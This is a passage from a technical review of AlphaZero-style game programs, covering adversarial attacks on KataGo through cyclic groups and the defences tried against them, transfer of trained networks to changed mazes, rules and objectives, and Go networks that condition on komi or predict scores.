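In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying all its liberties, the empty points next to it. The second adversary starts by placing a small group that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it with stones that form a ring, or cyclic group. The adversary gradually surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. For most of this time KataGo could save the ring, for example by capturing the small group inside it, and even a human with a few months' experience might find the right move.

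In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90 percent before move 10. The adversary began forming the inner group at move 20 and started to encircle the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until move 189. In most such games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99 percent for most of the game and often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

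David Wu, KataGo's creator, suspects that the network counts liberties by passing information from stone to stone, and that in a ring it cannot detect when the information has gone all the way around. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by changing one or two stones to break the ring while keeping the best moves the same and the score almost unchanged. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently. The difference was most visible in a few channels of the network's 26th layer, and later training on cyclic positions altered the same channels. This links the error to the ring shape but doesn't confirm that the network counts liberties repeatedly.

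### People and other programs

Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the Go server KGS, and also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. A human professional would almost never lose with that handicap. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another open-source program, when each ran 100,000 simulations per move.

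The adversary itself transferred less well. Without further training, it won 6.1 percent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make, so its predictions were often wrong for these programs. Human players have since used cyclic attacks successfully against both programs, and against FineArt and Sai. The weakness is therefore common to several programs trained in the style of AlphaZero, and it doesn't depend on an exact sequence of moves.

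### Why more search helps so slowly

The adversary used 600 simulations per move against every version of KataGo in this table.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman at a little over 128 simulations per move. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

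Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 to 10 million simulations improved its results against the adversary by the equivalent of about 460 Elo points, or 135 for each tenfold increase. More search helps much more in ordinary games. Wang and colleagues estimate that going from 1,600 to 80,000 simulations adds about 834 Elo points for an older KataGo network, or 490 for each tenfold increase, although this covers a lower range of simulation counts.

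Part of this small improvement came from the adversary's mistakes. The adversary assumed that KataGo would reply without searching, which became less accurate as KataGo searched more. It lost nine of the 50 games against KataGo with a million simulations, and in five of those it had reached a winning position. When Wang and colleagues made the adversary's search simulate KataGo's search as well, it found the right move in all five positions. Winning those five games would have raised its win rate from 82 to 92 percent.

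Search works well against the passing trick. The first adversary's win rate fell from 100 percent against KataGo's raw network to 15 percent against KataGo with 8 simulations, and by 32 simulations the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. The game ends if the adversary passes right after KataGo does, so the search needs to look only two moves ahead to find the true result.

A capture can be much further away. Nearly every leaf of the search tree where the ring is still on the board gets the same mistaken evaluation, so averaging doesn't help. Suppose that at each move, one in five simulations follows the line that leads to the capture. If the capture is three moves away, about 33 of 4,096 simulations reach it. If it is eight moves away, the expected number is 0.01, and 10 million simulations produce only about 26. The real proportions change as the search updates its estimates, but the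 number of simulations needed still grows very quickly with the distance to the capture.

The games fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to save the game and the earliest possible capture. The average was 6.4 in games that an earlier version of the adversary won when KataGo used 1,600 simulations, and 8.4 in games that the final version won when KataGo used 10 million. In ten positions from the first group of games, KataGo had chosen a losing move. It found a winning move in five of them with 50,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000. But in five positions from games that KataGo lost with a million simulations per move, it still chose a losing move after a billion.

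### Defences

Wu began training KataGo against the attack in December 2022. At first, about 0.08 percent of its self-play games started from hand-picked cyclic positions, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 400 test games against the new KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games when KataGo used 4,096 simulations and 17.5 percent when KataGo used 100,000. The adversary still relied on a ring, but at the side of the board instead of the corner.

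Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two other defences. For one defence, they ran nine rounds of training. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained a new adversary against the improved KataGo. The table gives the win rates of newly trained cyclic adversaries.

| Program under attack | Win rate against 4,096 simulations | Win rate against 65,536 simulations | Adversary's training compute, relative to the program's |
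|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% | 26% |

Each row uses a different adversary, so the higher rates in the second row don't mean that KataGo got worse. After nine rounds, KataGo beat every adversary from earlier rounds, but the next adversary defeated it with a smaller group inside the ring. Humans can handle these variants almost equally easily, but the networks seem to learn each one separately. The defended version was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66 percent of its games against the original KataGo at equal search.

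Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use a ring, in which the adversary induces KataGo to give up two stones for no reason. KataGo could normally capture one stone in return, but here the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and the adversary uses the delay to rescue a group that had seemed dead. The attack won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 simulations. More search helped KataGo more against this attack than against cyclic ones, as one would expect for a mistake that takes only a few moves to punish.

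The other defence was a new network design. Each layer of KataGo's convolutional networks combines information from neighbouring points, which might explain why the networks misjudge rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against this program. After further training, the adversary won 78 percent, even though the program used 65,536 simulations per move. A hybrid network from *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) made fewer errors on a set of cyclic positions but, according to Tseng and colleagues, was still vulnerable.

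Convolution is therefore not the whole cause. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. Rings are rare in ordinary games, and in self-play both sides use the same network, so if one side overrates a ring, the other does too and is unlikely to attack it.

KataGo has changed since these tests. *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions, says that training on blind spots and misjudged positions continued through 2025, and that small networks may be especially weak with very large groups. KataGo's training site lists the first official release with transformer networks in July 2026 and a switch to them for self-play in late August. It describes them as stronger and more efficient than all earlier models, but reports no tests against cyclic attacks. The results for the vision transformer suggest that the new design alone won't be enough to stop these attacks. But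 that transformer had no special training on cyclic positions, so its failure doesn't settle whether KataGo's new networks are vulnerable.

### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) edited positions from recorded games instead of training an opponent. They added either one stone or one of each colour where the stones should make no difference. They used KataGo with 800 simulations as the judge. A stone counted as meaningless if it lay in settled territory and changed the judge's estimate of the chance of winning by no more than 10 percentage points compared with passing.

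They then checked whether KataGo, with a smaller search budget, still played sensibly. A move counted as wrong if it lowered the judge's estimate by at least 50 points. To help the judge avoid the same mistake, they also made it consider the best move from the original position. They tested the attack on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games and counted it as successful on a game if it found at least one such error.

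| Simulations per move | Wrong move after adding one stone | Wrong move after adding up to two | Wrong evaluation after adding up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

Up to 25 simulations, search gave almost no protection against the two-stone attack. When the added stones make the prior of the correct move very small, a short search never tries that move. At 50 simulations the attack succeeded less often, and the remaining errors were harder to recognise. Amateur players could confirm every sampled mistake by the raw networks, but only 70 percent of the mistakes made with search. Unlike Wang and colleagues, Lan and colleagues did not test KataGo with thousands of simulations.

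The network made many of the wrong moves because it relied too much on the last move played. Averaging the prior with one computed from a reordered move history reduced the raw network's failures from 84 to 58 percent of games with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent with up to two. Wang and colleagues object that the edited history is unrealistic because it implies that KataGo chose a pointless move. They add that anyone who could force an opponent's moves would have easier ways to win. These are fair objections to calling the method an attack, but they matter less when it is used to test whether the network recognises equivalent positions.

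Lan and colleagues object that Wang and colleagues' adversary wins only under a scoring rule that counts dead stones. That is true of the passing trick but not of the cyclic attack, which captures the stones.

### Rare errors and general competence

A defender of KataGo can reply that such positions rarely occur in ordinary play. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo since 2019 without anyone learning to exploit rings consistently. Errors were also hard to find in Lan and colleagues' experiments. Their percentages count games with at least one error, and at 50 simulations their two-stone search for wrong moves called KataGo about 90,000 times per game on average. KataGo's ordinary results predict how it will do against a typical human much better than its losses to the adversary do.

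But ordinary results also depend on the opponent. KataGo's official ratings come from games between KataGo networks, which may share weaknesses. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary, so no single rating can predict all three results. Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that doesn't depend on average strength, and none of the defended programs met it. A program fails if an ordinary skilled human, taking over at well-chosen moments and without hindsight, would consistently do substantially better.

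A successful attack shows that a weakness exists but not how often it matters, and a failed attack shows even less, because a different adversary might still succeed. In the nine-round experiment, the adversaries from rounds five, six and eight did poorly against the versions of KataGo they had trained against, which made those versions look robust. The final adversary beat all of those versions, even at high search budgets.

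A new objective would lead a program into unfamiliar positions, but it should cause fewer failures than a trained adversary because it would not seek out positions where the program makes errors. It could still make some of the same errors more common. For example, a Go program that tries to finish with as many stones as possible might connect its stones into large groups, some of them rings. If its value network overrated the safety of these groups, an opponent who knew how to attack them might capture them even if the program ran a million simulations per move.

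## Experiments: changing the task while keeping the networks

The experiments so far kept both the game and the objective. Others train a network on one task and test it on another, usually under the name of "generalization" or "transfer". These names cover three different changes:

- **New surroundings:** the game works as before but has a different layout or different physical constants. For example, the walls of a maze move.
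- **New rules:** different moves are possible, or the same moves have different effects. For example, pawns may move sideways.
- **New objective:** every move has the same effect as before, but different outcomes score highly. For example, the player who gives checkmate loses.

A task has a transition function, which gives the probabilities of the next state after each action, and a reward function. New surroundings and new rules both change the transition function and differ only in degree, while a new objective changes the reward function. AlphaZero's search can use the correct version of either function as soon as a programmer supplies it, so in all three cases only the networks are out of date. Most positions that were good are still good after a wall moves, but they may not be after the objective changes.

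### Mazes with moved openings

*Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025) has the cleanest test of new surroundings. Tamassia and Böhmer trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 grid from the top left corner to the bottom right, past two horizontal walls that each had an opening on the left or the right. Some agents trained with the first opening on the left and the second on the right, and others with the reverse. For the tests, Tamassia and Böhmer moved one or both openings and gave the search the correct new maze, but left the networks unchanged. An agent that reached the goal after t steps scored 0.95^t, and one that took more than 100 steps scored 0. The results are averages over 10 training seeds with 10 evaluation seeds each.

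In the inverted mazes, where both openings had switched sides, standard AlphaZero failed, and larger search budgets hardly helped. Removing the policy prior from the selection rule improved some results in the other mazes, but they remained poor.

Tamassia and Böhmer then changed the search in three ways:

- They set the exploration constant c to 0, so the search always follows the highest average value. This also removes the prior from the selection rule.
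- After each move, the program keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant instead of starting a new one.
- The program blocks loops by deleting any action that leads back to a state already on the current path.

With the same networks, the modified search was close to optimal in every maze, even with small budgets. Restoring exploration or discarding the tree after each move lowered its scores in the inverted mazes, mostly at small budgets. Without loop blocking, the scores fell to near zero at every budget.

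Loops are so harmful because walking into a wall carries no penalty and leaves the agent where it was. Suppose the network still gives the cell in front of a closed opening a value of 0.8 and gives the detour 0.6. Each bump against the wall only multiplies the 0.8 by the discount of 0.95. If every simulation adds one more bump to the path, the average value of bumping drops below 0.6 after 11 simulations. The search can then start another loop by stepping back and forth between two cells. In one test position, a search without loop blocking built a tree of 512 nodes without reaching any cell past the wall.

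A search can therefore overcome badly outdated networks without retraining, but the conditions here were favourable. The grid has only 64 cells, so a search that never revisits a cell on its path soon reaches the goal, where the real reward replaces the network's estimate. This loop blocking would not help in a game like Hex, where positions cannot repeat because stones never leave the board. The test was also unusually hard in one way, because the networks received only the agent's coordinates as input and had no information about the new wall positions. The goal stayed in the same corner throughout, so the experiment did not test a new objective, as moving the goal would have done.

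### Other new surroundings

The Minipacman experiments by Hamrick and colleagues were less encouraging, because search with the real simulator only partly made up for training on few mazes. This search also had the correct maze, but it did not block loops, and Minipacman has randomly moving ghosts and no single goal to reach. Results were similar on new mazes from the training generator and on a hand-built maze modelled on Ms. Pacman. Hamrick and colleagues argue that a perfect model can't make up for a value network and prior that don't generalize, but that if they do generalize, it is unclear whether the agent needs a model at all.

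*Brick Tic-Tac-Toe* (Tan and Motani, 2022) tested AlphaZero on a game in which two players try to get four in a row on a 7×7 board with one blocked square. The first player can always force a win. Tan and Motani trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the blocked square in the centre, then moved that square one step diagonally. AlphaZero could win as first player on the training board but not on the new one. Two programs without neural networks won on both boards: a plain tree search with random playouts, and a minimax search that looked two moves ahead and used a hand-written evaluation.

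AlphaZero's network had an input that marked the blocked square, but this input never changed during training, so training gave the network no information about what it meant. A larger search budget was not enough for some positions of the blocked square. Training with at least two positions helped, and more variety helped further.

In *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of variety on MuZero using Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The scores in the table are averages over all games, scaled so that a reference minimum is 0 and a reference maximum is 1. The last column is for a MuZero also trained to reconstruct the screen from its hidden states.

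| Training levels per game | MuZero, training levels | MuZero, new levels | MuZero with reconstruction, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| unlimited | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

The number of training levels greatly affected the score on new levels but barely changed the training score. The results for 10 and 100 levels come from single training runs, but the trend is too large for that to matter much. Search and the learned model also helped. A similar agent that used Q-learning instead scored only 0.36 on new levels after training on 500 levels.

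Reconstruction also helped, whereas Hamrick and colleagues had found that a similar loss hardly changed MuZero's behaviour. MuZero's usual training may therefore leave out information that becomes important only in new surroundings. But a more accurate model didn't always play better. In the game Chaser, reconstruction let the model track the player's character several steps ahead, which standard MuZero could not do, yet both versions scored 0.24 on new levels. Two other losses, which compare predicted hidden states instead of images, raised the score to 0.89.

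Surroundings can also change through physics. Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, considered changes such as stronger gravity in Cart Pole or a more slippery surface in Frozen Lake, a grid world with holes to avoid. Their method keeps the old network out of the tree altogether. It runs a plain tree search in an updated simulator and then picks the action with the highest value of

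α · Q_old(s,a) + (1 − α) · G_new(s,a)

Here Q_old is the old network's estimate for the action, G_new is the average result of the new search, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The old estimate is biased but has little noise, and the new one is unbiased but noisy when time is short. Pettet and colleagues report that the mixture beat AlphaZero and Q-learning when the time for each decision was limited.

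They also prove a bound on how wrong the old values can be. If the probabilities of the next state change by at most η in total for any action, and no reward is larger than R, the optimal action values change by at most

γ · η · R / (1 − γ)²

If the agent in Frozen Lake always moved as intended during training but now slips to either side two-thirds of the time, η is 4/3. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is then 13,200, although no total reward can exceed 100. The bound is informative only when η is below about 0.01. Pettet and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose. In practice, the method relies on their hypothesis that good actions mostly remain good after a small change in the environment. The bound holds only if the rewards stay the same, so it does not apply to a new objective.

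### New rules

In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues moved trained networks from one board game to another. Their network design works on boards of any size, and they matched the games' inputs and outputs by meaning, so that "a stone of player 1" in one game corresponds to the same thing in the next. An AlphaZero-style program trained one network per game for 20 hours. The transferred network then played the new game against the network trained on it. Both sides searched with 800 simulations per move and the correct rules.

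A network trained on minishogi, a small version of shogi with fewer kinds of piece, won 97 percent of its games at full shogi without further training. The shogi network won none at minishogi. In Hex, the network trained on an 11×11 board won every game on a 13×13 board, and the 13×13 network won none on the smaller board. The high win rates partly reflect weak opponents, because games on large boards are slower and a network gets through less training on them in 20 hours.

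The networks usually failed when the changes were larger. In Breakthrough, a race to the far side of the board, networks trained on square boards won at most 3 percent of games on hexagonal boards. Win rates were also close to zero in most transfers between different games, even though the search used the exact rules of the new game.

Soemers and colleagues then trained each transferred network for another 20 hours on the new game. In Breakthrough, the networks first trained on square boards now won between 41 and 74 percent of games on hexagonal boards. These networks had trained for 40 hours in total and their opponents for 20, so a win rate near 50 percent means the earlier training helped little.

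AlphaZero's best-known results on altered rules involve no transfer. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of nine chess variants, including one without castling and one in which pawns can move sideways. Another variant counts stalemate as a win, which is a new objective by the definition used here. The results show that the training method works well with new rules, but they don't test whether an already trained network does.

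### New objectives

Soemers and colleagues also test a new objective directly. Misère Hex has the same board and moves as Hex, but the player who connects their two sides of the board loses. Diagonal Hex also changes only the objective, by counting diagonal links between cells instead of the usual ones.

| Trained on | New game | Games won without further training | Games won after 20 more hours |
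|---|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Misère Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 45% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Misère Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 3% |
| Diagonal Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11 | 0% | 6% |
| Diagonal Hex, 13×13 | Hex, 13×13 | 0% | 0% |

Without further training, the search lost every game in the table, although it had the correct scoring rule. One would expect this from the theory, because for most of the game the old networks direct the search towards making a connection, which now loses.

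Reversing the sign of the value network's output might help, but it wouldn't produce the right values, because the network estimates who will win when both players are trying to connect, and in Misère Hex both are trying not to. Soemers and colleagues don't report testing this.

Further training from the 11×11 Hex network worked very well for Misère Hex. To test whether the old outputs were hindering the training, Soemers and colleagues repeated the experiment after resetting the final layers before the policy and value outputs. The network still won 93 percent of games. Most of the benefit must therefore have come from earlier layers, which might, for example, detect chains of connected stones, as both games require. But the further training adjusted every layer, so the experiment doesn't show that retraining only the final ones would be enough.

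The Diagonal Hex results show that an old network is not always a good starting point. After 20 more hours of training, the transferred networks in the table lost nearly every game to networks that had started from random parameters. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the value outputs may be a poor match, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex. The results also vary a lot between training runs. Soemers and colleagues repeated these transfers with a correction for network size, which should have changed nothing because the networks were already the same size. The win rate rose from 6 to 42 percent on the 11×11 board and stayed at 0 on the 13×13 board.

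A smaller change of objective appeared to do no harm. In Broken Line, where players try to complete a diagonal line, networks trained to make lines of five won about half their games when the target was six, and vice versa. However, nearly every pairing in this game ended with a score close to 50 percent after further training. Perhaps most games are drawn or decided by who moves first, in which case the score is a poor measure of the networks.

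Anand and colleagues tested MuZero on new objectives in Meta-World, a set of 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. The tasks differ in their reward functions, so one might reward the arm for pushing an object and another for picking it up. The agents trained on 10 or 45 tasks and then attempted tasks they had never seen, first without further training and then after fine-tuning with a fifth as much experience as in the original training.

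| Training tasks | Agent | Success on training tasks | Success on new tasks | Success on new tasks after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | MuZero | 97.6% | 26.5% | 94.1% |
| 10 | Q-learning | 85.2% | 6.8% | 80.1% |
| 45 | MuZero | 77.2% | 17.7% | 76.7% |
| 45 | Q-learning | 55.9% | 10.8% | 78.1% |

MuZero did better than Q-learning on new tasks before fine-tuning, but it still failed most of the time. These figures don't measure how well its search can pursue a new objective, because the search never received the new reward function. The agent had to infer the task from its last 15 camera images and its past rewards, while its search maximized rewards predicted by a network that had learned from other tasks.

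After fine-tuning, agents succeeded on new tasks almost as often as on the training tasks. Pretrained agents also learned the new tasks faster than agents trained from scratch, but Anand and colleagues describe the benefit as weak. They suggest three possible reasons. The training data came from behaviour suited to the old tasks, and the model may emphasize features that mattered for the old rewards, which would be consistent with the theory of value equivalence. The agent also has to discover the new reward function by trial and error, which might be the main bottleneck even if the model is good. Before fine-tuning, image reconstruction made almost no difference to success on new tasks, although it had helped on new Procgen levels.

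A more direct test would give a trained MuZero the new reward function and leave its other networks unchanged, but none of the studies discussed here does this. Two 2026 studies mentioned earlier also change the reward, but Letcher and colleagues trained new policies for each new goal, and Tamassia, De Smet and Marra used a model designed for replaceable rewards. There is therefore little direct evidence on how an unchanged AlphaZero-style network performs with a new objective, and in these studies it comes mainly from small networks playing Hex.

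MuZero had no such difficulty when the new objectives closely resembled those in its training. On three Meta-World tasks where only the target position changed between training and testing, it succeeded every time. The Q-learning agent, which doesn't use tree search, succeeded at least 97.5 percent of the time, so most of this flexibility came from training on varied goals.

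## Game programs that take the objective as an input

In the Meta-World tests, MuZero handled new objectives when only the target position changed, because it had trained on many target positions. Programmers have deliberately designed Go and chess engines to handle changing objectives, in two main ways. An objective-conditioned network takes the board position and a description of the objective as input. An outcome-predicting network estimates the probability of each final result, and the search then assigns a value to each result.

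### Goals as inputs, outcomes as outputs

A value function that takes the objective as an input is usually called a universal value function, a name from Schaul and colleagues (2015). An ordinary value function V(s) is tied to one objective, whereas V(s, g) estimates how well an agent pursuing goal g will do from position s. In a maze, g could be the coordinates of the exit. Nearby exits give similar values, so training on some goals can improve the estimates for others. A program like AlphaZero would also need a policy prior that depends on g.

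An outcome-predicting network gives a probability P(x|s) for each possible outcome x. The search values a position at

U(s) = Σ P(x|s) · u(x)

where u is the utility, a function that says how much each outcome is worth. For the pawn-keeping chess program, x could be the number of pawns left at the end. Switching from "keep as many pawns as possible" to "keep at least five" would then mean rewriting u and nothing else.

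P(x|s) reflects what players did while they were trying to win, as with the chess games relabelled by pawn count. A new utility corrects the value of each outcome, but the predictions still assume that players are trying to win.

*Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (2024) combines the designs for agents that act without tree search. Its value network outputs a separate estimate for each of several objectives, and a set of weights ω combines these into one number. The weights are also an input to the network, because weighting speed more heavily than energy changes how the agent moves, and therefore both estimates. Training draws new weights at random for each update, so the agent practises the whole range of trade-offs between the original objectives, but does not practise any others.

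### One Go network for many komi values

Black moves first in Go, so White receives compensation points called komi, usually 7.5. Changing the komi doesn't affect which moves are legal, only which finished positions count as wins, so it sets a new, if mildly different, objective. Raising it means Black needs a larger margin to win. At a komi of 17.5, Black has to finish ten points further ahead than at 7.5.

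Wu, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Labelled Value Networks for Computer Go*, trained a value network with 41 outputs, one for each komi from −12.5 to 27.5. They played 30 million self-play games to the end and counted the points. If Black finished 3 points ahead, they labelled the game a win for Black at every komi below 3 and a loss at every komi above it, so each game trained all 41 outputs. In one sample position, the network's estimate of Black's winning chances was 68 percent with a komi of 0.5, 34 percent with 7.5 and 20 percent with 12.5.

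These labels have the weakness described above. Players playing with a komi of 7.5 have no reason to try for a 28-point win, so the label for a komi of 27.5 shows whether Black happened to win by that much, not whether Black could have.

The extra outputs nevertheless improved play at the ordinary komi, where the program won 60 percent of its games against a version with a single output. They also made it possible to adjust the komi during a handicap game, in which the weaker player starts with extra stones. The stronger player is then so far behind that its winning chances look close to zero whatever it plays, so the search can hardly distinguish good moves from bad ones. Wu and colleagues had the program plan as if the komi were closer to the value that would make the game even. The table shows its results when it gave handicap stones to an older version of itself, over 250 games per entry.

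| Handicap stones | Real komi throughout | Komi adjusted using the 41 outputs | Komi adjusted using random playouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.0% | 80.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 50.0% | 57.2% | 58.0% |
| 3 | 30.4% | 41.6% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 10.8% | 18.4% | 22.0% |

Given margins of error of 4 to 6 percentage points, adjusting the komi appears to help, but the two ways of adjusting it differ little in their results. Both programs in the last two columns used the network with 41 outputs to evaluate positions.

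Wu and colleagues separately tested how much it matters to use the right output. They took 2,630 human games that Black had won by half a point at a komi of 6.5 and restarted them ten moves before the end. The program won only 51.5 percent of the replayed games when it used the output for 6.5 instead of the one for 7.5. Because the games were so close to the end, the program's playouts often reached the true score, which made up for the wrong output.

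The network's predictions were also inaccurate for games between unequal players. At a komi of 0.5, it gave Black a 63 percent chance of winning from the empty board. Black won only 40 percent of human games with that komi, because players usually choose it when White is stronger. The scoring rule was correct, but the network's estimate was for two sides that play equally well.

### SAI's two-parameter curve

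SAI, short for Sensible Artificial Intelligence, is a modified version of Leela Zero that replaces the 41 outputs with two. Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2018), in *SAI*, tried the design on a 7×7 board, and Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, a second paper with the same short title, extended it to 9×9. For each position, the network outputs α, the number of points by which the player to move is expected to finish ahead on the board, and β, which measures how settled that lead is. The winning probability is

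ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β · (α + k + x)))

Here k is the komi from the point of view of the player to move, positive for White and negative for Black. The number x is an imaginary bonus that the search can add or subtract.

Suppose Black is to move and a single run of the network gives α = 10 and β = 0.5. The formula can then calculate Black's winning probability at different komi values without running the network again. At a komi of 7.5, the exponent is −0.5 · 2.5 = −1.25 and the probability is 78 percent. At a komi of 13.5, the exponent is +1.75 and the probability is 15 percent. If the position were more settled, with β = 2, the probabilities would be 99.3 percent and 0.1 percent.

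The curve is smooth, but the real relationship has steps. On a board with an odd number of points, the final difference is nearly always odd, so moving the komi from 3.5 to 4.5 rarely changes the winner. Wu and colleagues' outputs reproduced these steps. In the sample position, they were 51.2 percent at a komi of 3.5 and 51.1 percent at 4.5.

Each training game gives one result at one komi, which is too little to determine two parameters. Morandin and colleagues therefore branched some games. When one side was well ahead, the program sometimes started a second game from that position, with the komi changed to make the position even. On the 7×7 board, they could not get accurate estimates without branching. Branching also addresses the weakness in the 41-output network, because the players in a branched game are trying to win at the unusual komi.

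SAI's network does not receive the komi as an input. Morandin and colleagues worried that if it did, training could settle on any of the infinitely many pairs of α and β that give the right probability at that one komi. As a result, the policy prior is the same at every komi, even though a player who needs five more points should consider riskier moves. SAI has to find such moves through its value estimates.

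### Asking SAI for a higher score

A program that maximizes only its winning probability tends to play carelessly once it is ahead. In the settled position above, with β = 2 and a komi of 7.5, a move that keeps Black's lead at 10 points wins 99.3 percent of the time, and one that raises it to 14 wins more than 99.99 percent, so the search barely distinguishes between them. If the search subtracts an imaginary 2.5 points from Black's lead, the first move's winning probability drops to 50 percent, while the second's stays above 99.9 percent.

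SAI's search can do this automatically. A setting λ between 0 and 1 determines how far the search shifts the komi towards the value that would make the game even. The search then averages the winning probability over a range of komi values, and a second setting, μ, determines where the range begins. With both settings at 0, SAI plays only to win. With both at 1, it evaluates its moves as if the game were always even and tries to gain as many points as it can.

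Morandin and colleagues tested these settings on three strong 9×9 networks, with 1,000 simulations per move. The opponents were the same networks playing to win, and a much weaker network that was still better than a strong amateur. The table gives the results with White, with margins averaged over the games the strong networks won.

| Setting | Wins against equals | Winning margin | Wins against weak network | Winning margin |
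|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0 | 57.3% | 13.6 | 96.5% | 16.6 |
| λ = 1, μ = 0.5 | 50.8% | 16.5 | 85.2% | 28.9 |
| λ = 1, μ = 1 | 43.8% | 15.5 | 80.8% | 31.2 |

Against the weak network, the setting λ = 1, μ = 0 more than doubled SAI's margin and barely reduced its win rate. Against equally strong opponents, SAI won much less often when it aimed for more points. When it played Black, its win rate fell from 30 percent to 0.5 percent at the most extreme setting. Part of this drop came from applying the setting when SAI was behind, where it makes the position look better than it is. When SAI used λ = 1, μ = 0.5 only while its estimated winning chance was above 50 percent, it beat the weak network more often (90.7 percent) and by more (36.2 points).

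This is a case of retargeting. Training had mostly used λ = 0 or 0.1 and μ = 0, so the networks had little training in playing for points, yet changing a formula in the search produced much larger wins. But the new objective was close to the old one, and the networks had already learned from branched training what extra points were worth at many komi values. The table also doesn't include a network trained to maximize points, so it cannot show how much better such a network would do.

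SAI also won games under unfavourable scoring. The strong networks beat the weak one in 84 percent of games when the komi was shifted 4 points against them, 64 percent when it was shifted 6 points and 16 percent when it was shifted 8. In a series against Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of professional strength, SAI won a game as Black with a komi of 13.5, 6 points worse for Black than usual.

### KataGo

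KataGo uses both designs. Its network receives the komi and the rules as inputs, and it also predicts the final score. David Wu (2020), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes how training varied the game:

- **Komi:** In 95 percent of games, Wu drew the komi from a normal distribution with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 1. In the remaining 5 percent, the standard deviation was 10.
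- **Rules:** Games varied in whether a player may capture their own stones and in which repeated positions the rules forbid.
- **Board size:** Between 37.5 and 50 percent of games used the full 19×19 board. The others used sizes from 9×9 to 18×18, with larger boards more common.
- **Handicaps:** In 5 percent of games, Black got extra moves at the start, up to three on the full board. In most of these, a new komi compensated White.

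KataGo's whole network takes the komi as an input, so its policy prior, unlike SAI's, can change with the komi. Wu thinks the variety very likely had only a limited effect on learning speed and strength, though the published ablations did not test this separately.

The score output covers every possible final difference, giving a probability for each. The search uses a summary of this distribution, its mean and standard deviation, and maximizes the expected value of

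u(x) = sign(x) + c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The symbols are:

- x, the final score difference, including komi
- sign(x), which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss
- c, the weight on the score, 0.5 early in training and 0.4 later
- x₀, the score difference that the network predicts for the current position
- b, the width of the board

The arctangent limits how much a large win is worth. Maximizing the plain average score would favour reckless moves. For instance, a gamble with a 10 percent chance of winning by 100 points and a 90 percent chance of losing by 5 averages +5.5, while a certain half-point win averages only +0.5. Under KataGo's utility, the gamble gets −0.8 from the first term and the certain win gets +1, and the score term is too small to reverse that order.

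The formula determines how much winning probability KataGo will trade for extra points. On a full-size board with c = 0.4, one extra point near the expected score is worth 0.013. Since a win and a loss are 2 apart, this equals about 0.7 percentage points of winning probability. A hundred extra points are worth only about 18 percentage points. The search recentres the curve before every move by updating x₀, so each point still matters when KataGo is far ahead or behind.

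KataGo's self-play games used this utility too, so its networks learned from games in which the score affected the choice of moves. Predicting the score and the final owner of each point on the board also made training more efficient. When Wu removed these outputs, training took about 1.65 times as much computation to reach the same strength. The owner of each point shows which part of the board a network misjudged, which a win or loss alone doesn't.

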